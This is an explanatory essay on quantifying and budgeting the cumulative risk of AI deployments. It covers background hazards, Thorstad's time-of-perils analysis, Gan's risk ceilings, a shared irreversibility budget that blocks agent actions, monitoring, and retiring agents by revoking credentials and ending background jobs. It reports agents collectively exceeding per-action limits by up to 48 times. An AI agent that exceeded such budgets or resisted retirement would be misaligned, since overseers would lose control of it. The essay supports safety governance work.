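| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9,900 years | 0.00055% | 1 day |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 500,000 years | 0.055% | 110 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 990,000 years | 5.2% | 29 years |

A hazard with a one-in-a-trillion chance of striking each year is certain to strike eventually if nothing else strikes first. Something else nearly always will, so no sensible plan depends on that eventual certainty.

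The benefits of a deployment arrive before the ruin does. Suppose each year without the deployment is worth v and the deployment adds a benefit b to every year. The expected value of the future changes from v/λ to (v + b)/(λ + ε), which is an improvement exactly when

b/v > ε/λ.

With a background hazard of one in a million and an added hazard of one in 100 million, the deployment has to add more than 1% to the value of everything in the world, every year, to be justified. With the higher background hazard, adding about one part in 180,000 is enough. As the background hazard λ approaches zero, the required benefit grows without limit, which gives Taleb and colleagues' conclusion that no finite benefit can justify a lasting hazard of ruin. But their first and third premises are hard to reconcile, because if constant risks make ruin certain anyway, the future has a finite expected value and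 losing it does finite harm, unless each year is worth enough more than the last to make up for the risk.

This rule allows a lot of added risk when the world is already dangerous, which should make developers suspicious of it. If a thousand developers each added 1% of the background hazard and called it negligible, together they would raise the total to eleven times the background level.

A deployment can also lower other hazards. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and medicine from a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below 97%. Equivalently, x must be below 1 − m₁/m₀, where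 m₀ is the annual hazard of death before the launch and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch.

The 97% figure counts only the lifespans of people alive today. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic complains that it assumes away almost all moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that this focus on people alive today is only one component of a more plausible view. If the formula covers humanity's survival instead, m₀ and m₁ are hazards of extinction, which are far lower than any one person's hazard of death. If AI did not reduce them, any x above zero would shorten humanity's expected future.

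Waiting is another option. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of a launch against the background risk that builds up during a delay. Waiting improves the chance of survival as long as the launch risk x falls by more than λ(1 − x) per year, where λ is the annual background hazard. If λ is 0.1% and the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value every year, the best time to launch is after about 22 years, when the launch risk is 0.9%. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then 97%, compared with 90% for an immediate launch. Binder calls such estimates very speculative but found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble.

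### Whether humanity's risk will fall

All these calculations treat the background hazard as permanent. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in Aird's *What is existential security*, is about the risk of extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. Ord thinks humanity can and must reduce this risk. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 90.5%. Ord therefore calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future". But Ord thinks the required effort need not keep growing, because better institutions reduce the risk in many centuries at once, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

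Aird adds that the risk doesn't have to keep falling forever if it becomes low enough. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% by then.

The philosopher David Thorstad draws a different lesson from the same arithmetic. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, supposes that each century is worth v if humanity survives it and that every century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is worth four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries at 0.1%. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, or v/r in total, so the gain is

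fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the level of risk cancels out. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high, because the future it protects is likely to be short. Thorstad concludes that people who believe the risk is high, and will stay high, have weaker reasons to reduce it than they suppose.

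The usual reply is that humanity is in a temporary *time of perils*, after which the risk will fall very low. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing the risk enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

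| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that such a fall is coming. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology may make the future more dangerous. Hopes that humanity will become wiser lack detail. Space settlement would protect people from asteroids, but in the near future it probably wouldn't protect them from engineered diseases or hostile AI. An economic model by Aschenbrenner predicts that richer societies will spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero, but it treats consumption as the source of danger and assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period.

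These objections weaken the case for a fall in risk, but they change the practical conclusion only if they make such a fall very improbable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% per century after two centuries. The expected future is then about 644 centuries long, and more than 99% of that comes from the case where the risk drops. An extra one-off risk of 1% shortens the expected future by 6.4 centuries, compared with 0.04 centuries if the risk were sure to stay high.

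The same reasoning applies to a developer who adds a permanent hazard. If other risks stay high, the hazard changes little. If the other risks would fall fast enough for their sum over time to be finite, the hazard removes what would have been a real chance of lasting survival. A developer therefore cannot excuse a permanent hazard by pointing to how dangerous the world is now.

### An agent with no end date

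In most deployments, the background risk comes from mistakes by people and older software. Suppose a company's administrators have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of destroying its data beyond recovery, and an agent would have a one-in-2,000 chance. If the agent replaces them, a loss is still certain eventually, but the expected wait doubles to 2,000 years. If it works alongside them and prevents none of their mistakes, the wait falls to 667 years and the agent causes a third of all eventual losses. If the company plans to retire the database in 20 years, the chance of a loss is 2% with the administrators alone, 1% with the agent alone and 3% with both.

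An agent that is certain to fail eventually can still be a reasonable replacement for the administrators, but no one can promise that it will be safe however long it runs. A comparison of the agent with the administrators also has to include everyone who would bear the loss. Taleb and colleagues object to a company's executives taking risks for quarterly profits when the public bears the harm from their errors, and that objection holds even if the harm is finite.

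### What a deployment decision has to specify

The developer has to state how long the agent will run and in how many copies. With a total risk budget of 1%, 10,000 copies that each take one step per second for a year would have to meet the earlier limit of one in 31.5 trillion per step, far below anything a test could show. The developer can also start from the test evidence and calculate how long the agent can run. Three billion independent trials without a failure support a hazard below one in a billion per step, which allows 10 million steps within the same budget, enough for one copy to run for 116 days or 10,000 copies to run for 17 minutes.

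The budget has to cover the whole period, because a monthly limit bounds the total only loosely. The economist Li Gan examines such a limit in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a research group, has suggested as an example that each leading AI company be allowed a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. One company at that limit would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe within 30 months, and five would have a 78% chance between them if their risks are independent. As Gan notes, a budget for the total hazard would bound the probability directly. For one company's total to stay below 1% over the 30 months, its monthly risk would have to average about one in 3,000.

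Gan also separates the risk of having a system in use, which grows with time, from the risk of moving to a more capable one, which grows with each advance. A risk budget for deployment needs to include both. If an agent adds 0.01% for every month it runs and 0.1% for every new version, ten years with yearly updates use up about 2.2%. Updating half as often cuts that total by half a percentage point but doesn't change the risk from running the agent. Delay can even add risk. In Gan's scenario, whose numbers are judgments and not measurements, one set of rules lengthens AI development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

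*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a single risk budget for all the agents that act for the same person or organisation. The agents must act through a trusted program, which deducts an amount for each irreversible action before it happens and blocks any action that would exceed the remaining budget. In the paper's tests, separate checks on each action approved every one, and the agents together exceeded their limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept every run within the limit when the deductions were correct. Setting the correct deduction is still an unsolved problem, particularly when the actions' risks depend on one another.

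*CENTRY* (2026) describes continual monitoring of a different kind of budget, divided among an AI system's data, hardware and models. It warns that the total can look acceptable even when one component exceeds its share, because another makes up for it. Its method estimates how much of the budget each component uses at a given moment. An operator who wants to limit the risk of a long deployment also has to add these amounts up over time.

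A program can track how much of a risk budget has been used, but people have to set the budget. If a failure could harm only one customer, that customer can reasonably decide. If it could harm everyone, separate budgets are not enough, because 100 developers with independent risks of 0.1% each have a 9.5% chance of at least one violation among them. The 166 experts questioned in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set risk thresholds alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that leading companies' current safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

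Permission should expire when the period ends or the budget runs out, whichever comes first. It should also lapse if the developer adds copies, changes the model or its tools, or puts the agent to a new use, since the old evidence may no longer apply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says assessors will have to account for self-improving agents that keep changing, so a fixed yearly review may come too late for them. As with replanning, a renewal has to draw on what remains of the original budget.

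Operators can refuse to renew an agent's permission only if they can retire the agent safely. The Singapore document lists the tasks involved, such as revoking the agent's credentials, ending its background jobs and any agents it has started, and preserving the records that auditors will need. It leaves the question of how to do this safely to future research, so a developer who deploys an agent today has to work out and test a procedure before the first permission begins.
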